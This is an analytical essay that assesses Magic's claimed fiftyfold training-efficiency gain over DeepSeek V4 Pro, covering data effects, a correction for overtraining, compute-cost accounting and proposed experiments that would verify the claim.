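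During development, Magic tests each proposed change on a scaling ladder. It trains three models that span a factor of 100 in compute and keeps the change only if the fitted trend suggests that it will help at scale. The company reports that many ideas from the NanoGPT speedruns failed this test.

Two of the most common errors, a poorly tuned baseline and a baseline measured before its learning rate has finished decaying, are also unlikely here. DeepSeek had good reason to tune its own model well, and the weights it released are from a finished model. If Magic had stopped its own runs before the end of their decay, its losses would have been too high and it would have understated the gain. Magic reports no repeated seeds, but chance differences of 0.001 bits per byte would change the multiplier on code by only 20 to 35%.

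#### Data and algorithms together

Magic attributes its gain to tens of changes in architecture, optimizer, training objective and data selection. It doesn't report how much came from each, but the table suggests that data played a large part.

Magic's optimizer and architecture are the same in every cell, so the differences between the columns must come from the rival models. On code, the multiplier is 48 against DeepSeek V4 Pro and 47 against Nemotron. On worked maths solutions, it is 127 against DeepSeek and 15 against Nemotron. The most likely explanation is that Nemotron's training text contained much more material of this kind than DeepSeek's did. The rows differ in a similar way. Magic says it prioritizes coding and AI research over subjects such as local news and sport, and its multiplier on computer science papers is more than five times its multiplier on mathematics papers.

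Magic generated the worked solutions with another company's model, Kimi K3, and kept those with correct answers. A model trained on a lot of text written by similar models would predict such solutions unusually well, with no gain in efficiency on anything else. Magic doesn't disclose how much of its training text was written by such models, so the figure of 127 is the least informative in the table.

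A small advantage in loss can change the multiplier a lot because the loss curve is so flat. On code, Magic's loss falls only from 0.202 to 0.194 when compute rises tenfold. If better-matched training text lowered Magic's loss by 0.004 bits per byte, or 2%, removing that advantage would reduce the multiplier from 48 to roughly 20.

The gain is still real for Magic, but another developer who adopted Magic's architecture and optimizer without its data should expect a much smaller one.

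#### The correction for overtraining

DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on 33 trillion tokens with 48.9 billion active parameters, or about 675 tokens per active parameter. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, the best ratio at that budget is about 17, so V4 Pro has 39 times the optimal ratio. The formula from the section on model size gives

waste factor = [(0.3658 × 39^0.174 + 0.3478 × 39^(−0.183))/0.7136]^5.61 ≈ 3

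By this estimate, DeepSeek's recipe could have reached the same loss with a third of the compute, using about 170 billion active parameters and 3 trillion tokens. The multiplier on code falls from 48 to 16 if Magic's model is close to its own optimum, but stays at 48 if Magic overtrained as heavily as DeepSeek did. Nobody outside Magic can tell which is the case, because the company left the parameter and token columns blank for its own models and published only the product of the two.

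The factor of 3 is only a rough estimate. The law behind it was fitted to dense models, whereas V4 Pro is a mixture of experts. The formulas of Tian and colleagues put the optimum for one mixture-of-experts design at about 60 tokens per active parameter, which would make the waste factor 1.7. The law of Huang and colleagues, fitted to heavily overtrained dense models, would make it nearly 4. DeepSeek's text and tokenizer also differ from those used to fit these laws.

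DeepSeek's smaller model, V4 Flash, provides a rough check on the correction. It was trained on about 2,400 tokens per active parameter, so the same formula gives it a waste factor of 6.7. If the two DeepSeek models share a recipe and the correction is right, the corrected multipliers against them should be similar. On code they are 16 against V4 Pro and 4 against V4 Flash, and the other two main tests show about the same fourfold gap. The uncorrected multipliers for code, 48 and 29, are closer together. The dense law therefore probably overstates how much compute overtraining wasted in these models, or V4 Pro's training was inefficient for some other reason.

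#### Costs outside 6ND

Magic used 6ND for every model because the public reports don't give enough detail for an exact count. Magic says the attention compute that 6ND omits is a minority of the total, but it gives no figures for filtering, text written by other models or extra passes.

The prices in the announcement allow a crude check. A run of 1.58 × 10^23 FLOP for $0.5 million is about 3 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. The H100 in the earlier example, at 40% of its peak speed and $3 an hour, delivers about 5 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, and Magic's GB200 chips are considerably faster. High rental prices, low utilisation or arithmetic that 6ND doesn't count could explain the difference. The possible error is a factor of a few, which would reduce the claimed fiftyfold gain but not eliminate it.

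#### What remains unexplained

The multiplier on code is still above 10 after the largest of these overtraining corrections, a factor of nearly 4. Known gains from better optimizers are far too small to explain that, but better data could explain much of it. Patel and Han found a 12-fold gain from six years of improvements in text collections, though they measured it on benchmarks and with tiny models.

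Magic's record of its own progress is harder to explain. Its chart shows the recipe becoming 1.9 times as efficient between late 2024 and early 2026, then improving another 11-fold by July 2026 and another 24-fold by September. If each change saved 10%, a 24-fold gain would take thirty changes in two months, and their gains would have to multiply perfectly, which rarely happens. One or two changes may have been very large, or the July recipe may have had a serious flaw. Magic says that its early attempts to scale up failed in many ways and that it spent much of its effort finding bugs. The chart also implies a multiplier of 90 against DeepSeek V4 Pro, almost twice the headline figure, and Magic doesn't say which tests it averaged.

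The comparison after reinforcement learning doesn't settle the claim of 50 times fewer FLOPs. On 400 private competition problems, Magic's larger model solved 72% after a short run of reinforcement learning, while DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 65%. That is good evidence that the larger model is strong, but the claim is based on the smaller model, which solved 31%. This lower score doesn't refute the claim, because DeepSeek's model had probably received far more reinforcement learning.

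#### What would settle it

Magic could answer most of these questions without publishing its methods:

- The active parameters, total parameters and training tokens of its four runs would fix the overtraining correction. They would also show whether the matching model costs more to run than DeepSeek's.
- The share of training text written by other models, and the names of those models, would show how to read the result on worked maths solutions. A second set of solutions written by people would test it directly.
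- A complete count of operations, including attention and filtering, would replace 6ND.
- A grid of four runs would separate data from algorithms. Magic could train its own recipe and a public one, such as DeepSeek's published architecture, each on its own text and on a public collection.

The grid would be the most informative. At Magic's price per FLOP, a run of 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP costs about $35,000, and Magic has already done one of the four runs. The other three, plus some tuning of the public recipe on smaller models, would cost less than half as much as the run behind the claim. If the public recipe came close to Magic's loss when trained on Magic's text, most of the gain would come from the data. If it stayed ten times behind, Magic would have found the largest algorithmic improvement since the transformer, and an outside evaluator could confirm that without learning how it works.
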